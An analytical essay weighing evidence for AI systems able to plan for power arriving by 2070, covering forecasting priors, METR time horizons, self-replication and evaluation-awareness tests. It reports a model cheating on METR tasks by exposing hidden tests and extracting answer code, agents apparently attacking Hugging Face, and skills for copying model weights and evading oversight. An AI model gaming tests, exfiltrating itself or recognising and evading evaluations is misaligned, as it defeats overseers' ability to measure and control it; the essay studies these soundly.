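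A calculation in Davidson's report shows how much later AGI could be expected to arrive on such a view. The calculation assumes that AGI requires several independent breakthroughs and that researchers have sought each one since 1956 without success. Davidson gives each breakthrough a high starting chance, 50% in the first year, and lowers it with every failure.

| Breakthroughs still missing | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
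| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 61% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |

Someone who thinks three breakthroughs are missing can almost rule out AGI by 2036 and still give it a better than one in five chance by 2120. This calculation treats the breakthroughs as independent, which Davidson warns is an aggressive assumption. If researchers had already solved 997 of 1,000 problems, it would treat the last three as no easier. If progress on one problem usually makes the others look easier, rising test scores should shorten the expected wait by more than the calculation allows.

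If language models are a dead end, autonomy scores should level off well before the systems can do the work Carlsmith listed. So far the time horizons METR measures have kept lengthening. This counts against the view but doesn't refute it, because autonomy tests contain many tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding, and developers can train models most easily on such tasks. Military strategy and persuasion are harder to check. Even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence, APS systems could still come from language models, because Carlsmith's definition requires superhuman performance only at some set of powerful tasks.

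It may also be hard to tell whether language models were enough or a new method was needed, because developers now combine the models with reinforcement learning, software tools and teams of agents. If such a combination meets Carlsmith's conditions, people will disagree about whether the additions count as a new method.

### What years of failure add

Davidson's 2021 model, which counts each year since 1956 as a failed trial, has a simple rule for learning from the failures. The forecaster chooses f, the estimated chance of success in the first year, and v, the number of "virtual successes", which determines how slowly failures lower the estimate. After n failures, the estimated chance for the next year is

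*1 / (1/f + n/v)*

If f is 1/300, Davidson's central value, and v is 1, the 64 failures up to 2020 lower the yearly chance to 1/364. With a larger v, failures lower the chance less. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), 100 failures lower a starting chance of 1/100 to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

The model generalises Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century answer to how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it always has. Laplace's rule sets f at 1/2 and v at 1. Epoch AI points out that under this rule, the scientists at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually taken as the start of AI research, would have had to give AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten.

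All these versions imply that AGI will arrive eventually if the effort keeps growing without limit, which is why Davidson adds a separate weight for "AGI is impossible". He updates it on the failures:

*new weight = w / (w + (1 − w) × q)*

Here w is the initial weight and q is the chance of seeing that many failures if AGI is possible. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 64 failures in a row is 1/65, so an initial 20% rises to 94%. Davidson once gave the result as 92%, with a 1.6% chance of AGI by 2036. That looks like a mistake, because the formula matches all seven comparable results in his report, and 92% would correspond to about 45 failures. With 94%, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1.1%.

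With either figure, a forecaster who thought AGI would be easy can end up giving it a lower chance than one who expected a long wait. With a 20% initial weight on "impossible", the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9% if f is 1/10, 7.9% if it is 1/50 and 3.2% if it is 1/300.

If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, an initial 10% probability that AGI will never arrive rises to only 12% by the end of 2020, and an initial 20% rises to 23%. If 2026 also ends without AGI, the 23% rises by only about 0.3 percentage points, because six more years without AGI are unsurprising when the yearly chance is so low.

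The update is larger when Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Computing power has grown rapidly, so this definition produces many more failed trials, and the same 20% rises to 29% by 2020 on his middle assumptions and to 50% on one of the more aggressive settings. Larger training runs have since helped to raise autonomy test scores, but Davidson's model counts those runs as failures.

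Davidson left out the achievements of AI research, physical limits and theorems from computer science, so his figures don't account for test scores or the impossibility arguments. In an appendix, he discusses how readers might adjust for some of the missing evidence. The distance between existing systems and AGI should lower the probability for the next few years; how much depends on the size of the gap and how quickly and steadily the systems are improving. Expert surveys and Cotra's estimates should raise the probability for the coming decades, and economic trends could move it either way. All these adjustments concern when AGI might arrive, and the appendix doesn't discuss what should change the probability that it is impossible.

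That weight also covers very late arrival, which its name doesn't suggest. Davidson increased it to allow for the possibility that AGI has so many independent parts that a century of work would almost certainly fail to produce it. He left out bans and catastrophes.

### An illustrative update

To see how rising scores affect all these possibilities together, we can assign each a starting probability. We then estimate how likely autonomy scores would have been to rise about as fast as they did between 2021 and 2026 if each possibility were true. The numbers are illustrative. "Impossible" includes systems that nobody will ever be able to afford, and "halted" means permanently halted, by political choice or catastrophe.

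| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of the rise if true | Product | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current methods suffice | 35% | 0.6 | 0.21 | 60% |
| New methods needed, and found | 45% | 0.2 | 0.09 | 26% |
| Impossible | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3% |
| Halted | 10% | 0.4 | 0.04 | 11% |

Each product is the starting probability times the chance of the rise. The products add up to 0.35, and dividing each by that total gives the last column.

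The rise in test scores is most probable if current methods suffice, but even then its probability is well below 1 because progress could have been slower. Scores would have been more likely to stall if the field needs new methods or if the goal is impossible. A future halt is only weak evidence about how well today's methods work, so the probability of the rise given a halt should be near 0.375, the average for the two hypotheses under which the systems arrive.

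The probability that such systems never arrive falls only from 20% to 14%. The probability that they are impossible falls by more than two-thirds, but the probability of a halt rises slightly and now makes up four-fifths of the 14%. The evidence is just 1.5 times as probable if the systems arrive as it is if they never arrive, a figure called the *likelihood ratio*.

The update has a much larger effect on the relative probabilities of the two hypotheses under which the systems arrive. Current methods account for 44% of the total probability of arrival before the update and 70% after it. Suppose that systems that arrive through current methods have a 95% chance of doing so by the end of 2070, and those that need new methods have a 60% chance. The probability of arrival by 2070 then rises from 60% to 72%. With unchanged timing, the lower chance of "never" would have raised it only to about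 65%, so most of the increase comes from earlier expected dates.

These results depend on the chances in the third column, which other people could reasonably set differently.

| Change to the third column | Current methods | New methods | Impossible | Halted | "Never" in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 26% | 3% | 11% | 14% |
| Impossible: 0 | 62% | 26% | 0% | 12% | 12% |
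| Impossible: 0.4 | 55% | 24% | 11% | 11% | 21% |
| New methods: 0.4 | 48% | 41% | 2% | 9% | 11% |
| Halted: 0.2 | 64% | 27% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Halted: 0.6 | 57% | 24% | 3% | 16% | 19% |

Even if the rise in scores had ruled out impossibility, "never" would still have a probability of 12%. Anyone who agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that impressive decoys were to be expected, or who thinks that scores have risen only because spending has, could fairly say that the rise had a 0.4 chance of happening even if the systems are impossible. "Never" then becomes slightly more likely than it was at the start. A defender of LeCun's view might say that language models were always going to get better at coding, so the rise had a 0.4 chance of happening even if new methods are needed. The case for current methods then becomes much weaker, but the probability of "never" falls to 11%, because the rise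 now fits both hypotheses under which the systems arrive.

Hindsight can bias these chances, since people who now say the rise was to be expected might not have predicted it in 2021. Counting every new model as separate evidence would also be a mistake, because successive models share most of their methods. But even if we apply the whole update twice, the probability of "never" is still 11%, nearly all of it from a halt.

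### Alarming results and the chance of a halt

Test scores may also help cause a halt. If alarming results make governments or companies more likely to stop, a halt will follow a steep rise in scores more often than it follows a stall, and the 0.4 for "halted" is too low. At 0.65, the rise in scores leaves the probability of "never" unchanged at 20%, because impossibility becomes less likely and a halt becomes more likely by the same amount.

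Developers paused some of their work in 2026, prompted more by what their systems had done than by test scores. In July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September, after further incidents, the Associated Press reported a broader pause, which OpenAI said would last until it was confident it had additional safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed.

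By early October 2026, none of this amounted to a lasting halt. Individual companies had paused some of their own work, but the pauses of known length had lasted only weeks, so they would delay arrival by weeks at most. Companies can also withdraw promises to stop. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). At the end of September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

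A permanent halt would have to bind every capable developer in every country. If computation keeps getting cheaper, these will include smaller and smaller groups, able to afford what only the largest companies can afford now. Governments might deal with this by controlling the production of advanced chips. A ban could also become easier to maintain over time if researchers came to see the work as wrong. Few scientists try to clone human beings, apparently more because they think it's wrong than because laboratories are constantly inspected.

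High scores can also make a halt less likely. They suggest larger profits and greater military advantages, which give companies and governments more reason to continue. They also suggest that the systems will arrive sooner, which leaves less time for a ban to take effect first. Whether high scores help or hinder a halt overall probably depends on whether people see the results as a threat or an opportunity, and in 2026 the leaders of AI companies and the American president disagreed about which they were.

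A pandemic or a nuclear war could end AI research, but test scores have little to do with how likely either is. To prevent APS systems permanently rather than delay them, the disaster would also have to keep the science from ever recovering. AI could itself cause such a disaster before APS systems exist, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. Greater capability could in this way make APS systems less likely to arrive.

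### When a ban would make the premise false

Carlsmith's first premise requires only that APS systems become possible and financially feasible, so a ban on building them wouldn't necessarily make it false. A ban would make the premise false if it stopped the research before anyone found a workable method, or restricted chips so tightly that nobody could get the necessary computing power. It's less clear whether heavy fines would make it false, because Carlsmith didn't say whether "financially feasible" includes the cost of breaking the law. The ordinary meaning of the phrase suggests the cost of building the system. Someone could also read "possible" as a claim about what nature allows, which no law could make false.

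So only part of the 11% for "halted" in the illustrative update counts against the premise. If half of that 11% is for bans that come after the systems have become feasible, the probability that the systems never become feasible is about 9%, compared with 14% that nobody ever builds them. Rising scores probably increase that share, because they suggest that less work remains before the systems become feasible.

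The date in the premise also matters. Suppose a worldwide ban on the research begins in 2030, before anyone has found a method, and ends in 2075, and developers succeed in 2085. The premise that the systems arrive before 2070 is then false, even though they arrive later. A forecaster who expects such a ban should move probability from "before 2070" to "after 2070" and leave "never" unchanged.

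## What tests of autonomous work show, and what models make of them

METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of how well AI systems work alone. They come from just over 200 tasks, nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so how relevant they are to APS systems depends a good deal on how METR chose and timed those tasks.

### From human working time to a score

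METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, an average that one very slow person can't distort much. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

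Each model then makes six separate attempts at every task, working step by step with software tools until it finishes or runs out of its allowance of time or text. Programs score the attempts, and reviewers look for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)*

Here t is the length of the task in human working time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

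METR's 50% figure for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives the 80% figure as about 4 hours. If we treat the 16 hours as exact, b is 1, so the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. The curve then gives a 67% chance of success on an 8-hour task, 33% on a 32-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task.

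A smooth curve hides large differences in performance between tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times also come from people new to the work. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a freelancer or new employee could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project would be faster. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.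 A long horizon in programming therefore doesn't imply one in military strategy or persuasion, which are also on Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks.

### From minutes to days

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
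| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values date from January 2026, when METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

According to the 2025 paper, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold per year. In METR's January table, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. Later estimates are closer to four months, or eightfold growth per year.

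The time horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, reanalysed the data to allow for error in the human times, which widened the intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

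If every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3 in the same direction, and horizons double every four months, the trend reaches any given length only about five months earlier or later. An error that grows with task difficulty would matter more. For instance, if METR's strongest professionals did its hardest tasks, those tasks would look too short and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data and has asked METR for it.

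Some models also cheat on these tests. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to expose hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating.

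Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its test set has too few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Once a model can do most of the longest tasks, the estimated task length at which it succeeds half the time depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve fitted to its results.

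METR responded with new tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results relevant to automating AI research. The new set includes more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential growth in some abilities but weaker results on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

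### Skills a system would need to copy itself

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers and keep running there, a kind of autonomy that METR's tasks mostly leave out. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides this ability into obtaining money and computing power, stealing the file of numbers that makes up the model, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running. It tests these skills with 20 families of tasks.

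Given ten attempts, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would survive for long. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reported a success rate on its self-replication tests of 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025.

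These tests measure separate skills, but a real attempt would need all of them in sequence. If an attempt had six steps and a model had an 80% chance at each, it would complete all six only 26% of the time. The tests also don't establish strategic awareness, because even a simple computer worm can copy itself without planning. They are better evidence for advanced capabilities, since several of the skills overlap with hacking, which is on Carlsmith's list of such capabilities.

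### No early plateau, and an untested ceiling

The leading time horizon of language-model agents has grown at least sixteenfold since early 2025, which is strong evidence against the view that they would stall at tasks of about an hour. It is much weaker evidence about a ceiling somewhere between tasks that take a day and tasks that take months, because growth towards a ceiling looks almost like unlimited growth until the ceiling is close.

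Suppose the horizon starts at 1 hour and, growing exponentially, reaches 16 hours after four doublings. In the same time, an S-shaped curve with the same initial growth would reach 15.8 hours if it leveled off at 1,000 hours (about half a working year), and 13.9 hours if it leveled off at 100. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was far too wide to distinguish these cases.

METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-shaped trend. It had seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. Cancer researchers have the same problem when a trial ends before the survival curve flattens.

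Some evidence from outside the test set suggests that agents, at their best, can do more than their measured horizons imply. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or converted a very large game to run on another system, any of which would take one person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect. These projects are also very well specified. A programmer can test a compiler by running it on thousands of existing programs, but has no similar way to check whether a research programme is worth starting.

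The November results are what we would expect if reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, were improving models first on easily checked tasks and then, slowly, on the rest. They also fit a lasting limit on what this kind of training can teach.

A ceiling at week-long tasks could delay APS systems by decades but, like other doubts about current methods, it would mostly affect their timing.

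### A score that went from under 1% to over 60%

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general reasoning, released *ARC-AGI-3*. It puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. The highest score by a leading model at release was 0.5%.

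In July Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. It scored 99.9% with software that managed its working memory using features OpenAI had designed, and with that setup it used fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of the levels.

The 0.5% result looked like good evidence that language models lacked an ability people have, but only for a few months. The low scores on METR's new judgment tasks may not show a permanent limit either. The 62.7% and 99.9% results came from the same model on the same day, so some of what looks like a limit of a model may be a limit of the software around it.

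But the puzzles are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, and they have definite goals that a program can check, even though the player must discover them. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore better evidence of how quickly models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar environment than of how well they choose worthwhile goals in an open one. The foundation doesn't regard solving the puzzles as proof of AGI.

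### Slower gains in real research

Current systems look less impressive in tests of real research. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS projects (NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference). The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two projects are a small sample, but the agents failed in the part of the work that METR's original tasks hardly measure.

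OpenAI has much more data from its own staff. Its *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

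Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that agents at OpenAI complete real research tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. For agents at Google, his figure is about 9 minutes. Extrapolating METR's trend gives task lengths 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

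The choice of 80% greatly affects this argument. As a rough check, we can fit the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two pairs of percentages, treating each task as if its length were the geometric midpoint of its group's range.

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

In these seven months the 50% horizon grew about 2.6-fold, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's rate. The fitted 80% horizon hardly moved, even though agents became much better at long tasks, because success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer.

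The estimate is imprecise because each curve has only two points, and both 80% figures are well below the length of the shortest tasks used in the fit. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved. But the calculation suggests that Naam and METR are partly measuring different things. Reliability on real work seems to be improving slowly, while the length of the longest tasks that agents can sometimes complete is growing quickly.

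The 33-fold gap that Naam finds at OpenAI is about five doublings. Closing it would take about two years if horizons on real work double every five months, or about eight years if they double every nineteen months, as the 80% figures in the table would imply. Either way, the gap would close decades before 2070. Naam's criticism therefore weakens a forecast for 2028 much more than it weakens Carlsmith's premise, unless progress on real work eventually stops.

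### Turning scores into dates

The AI Futures Project uses such measurements in its AI Futures Model to forecast the Automated Coder, an AI system that a leading company would value more than its entire human programming staff. The model tracks *effective compute*, the computation used to train an AI system, adjusted for methods that get more out of each unit. Effective compute grows as companies buy more chips and researchers improve their methods, and it grows faster as AI takes over some of the research.

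To produce a date, the model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute makes an Automated Coder possible. The original version estimated this from time horizons. A forecaster chose the horizon an Automated Coder would have, and the model calculated how much additional effective compute would be needed for the trend to reach it.

The model's creators see serious problems with this method. They don't know which time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. A system might complete half of all year-long programming tasks and still lack some skill that a company needs every day. The creators also report strong disagreement about how much horizon growth will speed up as effective compute increases, and the assumed speedup can greatly change the forecast.

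In mid-2026 they therefore added two other methods. The one they prefer uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers. Its simplest version assumes that the uplift minus 1, the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially:

*months until the Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))*

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift an Automated Coder would provide, and d is the number of months the gain (uplift minus 1) takes to double. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

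The present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average in an April 2026 survey, but they may overestimate it. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04, the low end of a METR study's results, as roughly the lowest plausible value. The wait is 13 months with a present uplift of 4, and 44 months with 1.04.

The remaining method assumes that the leading AI company's annual revenue will keep rising tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Forecasters then guess what that company's annual revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. This links the forecast to something customers pay for, but revenue also depends on factors such as how much of its computing power the company uses to serve customers.

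Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him basically the same answer. He had chosen his estimates before seeing the results, which makes the agreement more convincing. Still, one person chose all the estimates, and the project acknowledges that its forecasters could have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three methods also assume that the same general growth in AI capabilities will continue, so they would probably all be wrong if it stopped.

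The uplift formula always gives a finite waiting time, because a gain that keeps doubling eventually reaches any target. Changing the estimates can therefore only move the date. The full model has the same assumption built in, though it's harder to see. It represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve that levels off *above* 100%, which guarantees that AI can do all of them at some finite level of capability. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important tasks. The model's creators think that's unrealistic. They may well be right, but they assumed this from the start rather than inferring it from test scores.

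The forecasts also assume that progress goes "as fast as is technically feasible". This excludes regulation and voluntary pauses, and therefore most futures in which a halt prevents APS systems from ever arriving. The model can be very informative about how soon an Automated Coder might arrive if work continues, but its output shouldn't make anyone much more confident that one will arrive at all.

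Brendan Halstead, one of the model's co-authors, thought its results were too confident. With his own estimates, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly because there might be unknown problems and because progress might slow if AI systems' judgment and alignment improved more slowly than their technical skills. He also saw reasons to expect faster progress, including early evidence that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas would work, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

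The cut left the chance of arrival between 2030 and 2035 at about 20% and doubled the chance of arrival later or never, from about 10% to 20%. Halstead didn't say how much of that second 20% he would assign to "never". His co-author Eli Lifland had made a similar correction to an earlier model, moving its median for a slightly stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030. In mid-2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

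The project shortened its forecasts again in November, after METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reviews the new forecasts and points out that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen. This sensitivity makes the model's dates for the next few years fragile, but matters less for a deadline in 2070.

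A correct forecast of the Automated Coder would not be a forecast of APS systems, because software could replace all of a company's programmers without using any knowledge of power in its plans. Reaching the milestone would still suggest that APS systems were closer, since automated programmers could speed up the research that leads to them.

### What happens if spending growth slows

Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the influential argument in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that powerful AI systems will either arrive by around 2028 to 2032 or take much longer. AI has improved quickly partly because companies have kept multiplying the computing power and the number of researchers they devote to it. They can't do so for long because money, electricity, chip production and qualified people are limited. Todd expected these limits to start slowing this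 growth around 2028 to 2032, after which each year would bring less progress.

Time horizons can illustrate the effect, again with invented numbers. Suppose horizons double three times a year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, then once every two years, and APS systems become possible after a certain number of these doublings. If the systems need 12 doublings, they arrive at the end of 2030. If they need 15, they arrive at the end of 2036, and if they need 20, at the end of 2046. Without the slowdown, 15 doublings would take until 2031 and 20 until 2033.

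Suppose a forecaster is certain the systems will arrive eventually but unsure how many doublings they need. The forecaster models that number with a lognormal distribution that has a median of 16 and a log-standard deviation of 1. Good test results then lower the median to 12.

| Pace after 2030 | Doublings needed (median) | By end of 2030 | 2031–2070 | After 2070 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
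| Unchanged | 16 | 39% | 60% | 2% |
| Unchanged | 12 | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| Slower | 16 | 39% | 37% | 24% |
| Slower | 12 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| Slower | 12, with a wider spread | 50% | 27% | 23% |

(Rounding makes the first row add up to 101%.) If the pace stays the same, nearly all the probability falls before 2070 whatever the results, so good scores add only about 1 percentage point to the chance of arrival by then. If the pace slows, they add 8 points, raising the chance from 76% to 84%. A forecaster who expects a slowdown therefore has more reason to care about today's scores when judging Carlsmith's premise, because agents that don't arrive early may not arrive by 2070.

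In the last row, the forecaster increases the log-standard deviation to 1.3, perhaps because the tests contain so few tasks longer than a day. The chance of arrival by 2030 still rises by 11 points, but the chance of arrival after 2070 falls by only about 2. Most of those 11 points come from the years between 2030 and 2070. Good scores can therefore make very early arrival much more likely while barely reducing the chance of very late arrival.

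Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Not all of this money goes to AI. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

If investment keeps growing at 77% a year, the four companies will invest about $7.1 trillion in 2030, roughly 6% of the world's current annual output. They might get some of the way there if AI revenue keeps growing quickly, but they can't sustain that rate through the 2030s. Computing power could still grow after spending levels off, because chips keep improving, but more slowly. The spending data therefore support the claim that a slowdown must come, but not the claim that it will come by 2030.

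*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an online essay from early 2026, predicted an earlier slowdown, with progress returning to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It attributed some of the recent speed to companies spending more of their computing power on reinforcement learning. That share can rise from almost nothing to a large fraction only once, and after that reinforcement learning can grow no faster than total computing power. METR's November results still showed exponential growth in some abilities, so the slowdown hadn't clearly begun, but the prediction also covers 2027.

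Todd's argument would be weaker if AI systems did enough of the research to replace other inputs. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how far this had already happened. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

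Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) said the report "is missing too much". METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. It added that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

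The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about training computation, since companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. The disagreement matters after 2030. Research could keep speeding up after spending growth slows if AI labour caused most of the acceleration, but would probably slow too if money caused it. AI labour also needs computing power. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of coding agents a day by October, so even automated research would depend partly on the supply of chips.

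METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study and had little confidence in that conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, it only covers the period to late 2027, before Todd expected the limits to take effect.

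## What situational-awareness tests add

An agent could finish a week's worth of programming without a useful understanding of its own position in the world. Carlsmith's premise also requires the agent to have that understanding and use it in its plans. Researchers have no direct test of this, so forecasters have to rely on situational-awareness tests, which measure related knowledge.

Results on these tests are better evidence about whether APS systems can exist than about when they will arrive. The results also complicate the rest of the argument, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

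### From self-knowledge to recognising tests

The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024, has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Models must answer questions or follow instructions using what they know about themselves. In one category, they read short excerpts of text and judge whether each comes from a test or from deployment.

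Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025) came closer to testing planning. Eleven of its tests measure whether a model can reason about itself and its surroundings to achieve a goal, and five measure whether it can reason about oversight and get around it. None of the models DeepMind tested reached a level it found concerning. DeepMind wanted to use such failures as evidence of safety, arguing that a model that can't pass the tests almost certainly can't do severe harm by scheming. Passing the tests would not show that a model can do such harm.

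Most later work is about *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

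*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and newer material, 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. It asked each model up to five questions, chosen to bring out its best performance, including whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anybody in the real world. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. At each of the three companies with closed models, the newest model did best. Some of Anthropic's gain probably comes from size, because its comparison runs from the small Haiku line to the large Opus line.

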